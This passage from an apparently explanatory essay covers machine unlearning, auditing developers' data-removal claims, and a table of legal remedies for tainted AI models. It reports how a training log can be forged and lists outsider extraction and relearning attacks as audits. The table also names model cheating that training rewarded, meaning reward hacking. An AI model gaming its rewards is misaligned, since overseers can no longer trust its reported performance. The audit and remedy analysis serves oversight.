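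Suppressing a model's outputs does not satisfy a law that requires removing data, because the data can still affect the weights. Removing the data does not reliably prevent an output either, since a model retrained without one patient's records may still predict the patient's illness from similar patients and a few details in the prompt. Some suppression tools also conflict with removal. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to be able to recognise him, so the company must keep some information about him.

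Copyright adds a difficulty because courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and no formula can decide this for every case. A method that suppresses anything resembling a protected cartoon mouse may also suppress parodies, which can be lawful, and other cartoon mice.

Bogen and colleagues also see a problem with using retrained models as evidence. A developer might retrain without an author's book, get a similar output and argue that the book made no difference. But the remaining data may include long quotations or imitations of the book, and two models trained on the same data can give different answers. The same problems apply to comparison models used to test whether one model's skill came from another. An expert would first have to search the data for other traces of the work, then train several models of each kind and compare their averages.

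Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask for reasonable best efforts rather than perfect results. This standard is sensible when a songwriter's lyrics slip past a good filter once in a million answers, since the developer can fix the fault and compensate the songwriter. It is less suitable for a stolen medical record or a dangerous ability, where a single failure may do irreversible harm. A developer that cannot remove the data in such cases should restrict access to the model until it has retrained it. Bogen and colleagues also doubted that removal methods would improve much soon. They have mostly been right about finished language models, because even the best methods of 2026 have reduced recovery of the removed material without ruling it out.

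### Proving that the data are gone

In general, an expert cannot inspect a model's weights and certify to an owner that a book is no longer in them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed why. Training software averages the slopes from a batch of examples before it adjusts the weights. If two examples would move a weight by 2 and 4, the average is 3, and two others that would move it by 1 and 5 give the same average. Different data can therefore lead to the same weights, so the weights alone do not show which data the developer used.

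A training log is better evidence, but a dishonest developer can forge one. The log records the checkpoints, the examples in each batch and the settings, so an auditor can repeat a step and see whether it leads to the next checkpoint. The auditor has to tolerate small rounding differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues exploited this tolerance with a small network that reads handwritten digits. For each step that had used a certain example, they tried many batches without it and kept the one that changed the weights in the most similar way. With large batches, the mismatch was only about one part in a million. A developer could then use the forged log to claim that the network had never seen the example, without having changed the weights.

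The paper reports tests on only a small network and acknowledges that stricter checks might catch its attack. But its conclusion holds for large models too. A developer can prove only that it followed a certain procedure, and only if someone outside the company can check this. The FTC has usually accepted a sworn statement, which shows even less.

To check a claim of removal, a regulator would need the data inventory and the family tree of models that Mukherjee and Chang want developers to keep. The inventory should hold a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and the family tree should give the location of every copy of a model. The regulator would also need the full training log, including the order of the data and the random numbers used, and the code for the removal procedure. It would also need test results from before and after the removal, and relearning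 and compression attacks chosen by an outsider.

These records are more reliable if the developer deposits the fingerprints with a third party before training, because it then cannot swap files afterwards without being detected. If the regulator also supplies the random number that fixes the order of the data, the developer cannot pick convenient batches. The auditor can then repeat a random sample of steps. If 1 per cent of all the training steps are false, checking 300 gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A few pirated books among trillions of tokens would probably escape such a check, so it is better at detecting large violations than small ones.

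These measures have to be in place before training starts. For older models, a regulator can often only compare the surviving records, question the engineers and test the model. It should treat the result as evidence, not proof.

### Which remedy fits which taint

The suitable remedy depends on whether the complaint is about the data, an output or the model's conduct. The table applies to cases where a wrong has been established and the developer still controls the weights.

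| Taint | Remedy that fits | Main cost | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated books that the developer could have bought | Pay the authors, destroy the files and keep the model | Damages well above the shop price | Download records, payments and an audit of the deleted files |
| Personal data that supply most of a specialised model's value | Delete the model, or retrain it on lawful data | A modest training run and lost sales | Data inventory and an audited training log |
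| A few personal records in a large general model | Block the outputs now and leave the records out of the next model; restrict access if the block fails | Filters and testing, and some harmless answers blocked | Attempts by outsiders to extract the records, then the next model's data inventory |
| A protected text that the model can recite | License it, or suppress it until the next retraining | Royalties, or filters that also block some lawful uses | Extraction tests on the model without its filters |
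| A leaked trade secret | Block the secret method, or suspend the model if the block fails; pay for the head start | Lost sales during the ban, or a royalty | Tests by an expert bound to secrecy, and dated records of the leak |
| A rival's answers obtained by deception | Pay for the deception; go back to an earlier checkpoint if the answers hold users' private data | Damages, and possibly a repeat of fine-tuning | Account records and the family tree of models |
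| Cheating that training rewarded | Quarantine the model, repair the tasks and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the cheating | A repeat of reinforcement learning | Behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and the reward records |
| Dangerous knowledge | Filter the data before training and control access to the model | Under 1 per cent more computing for a new model; a full retraining for an old one | The filter's code, and relearning attacks by outsiders |
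| Test answers in the training data | Discard the score and use a new test | Writing new questions | Scores on questions written after training ended |
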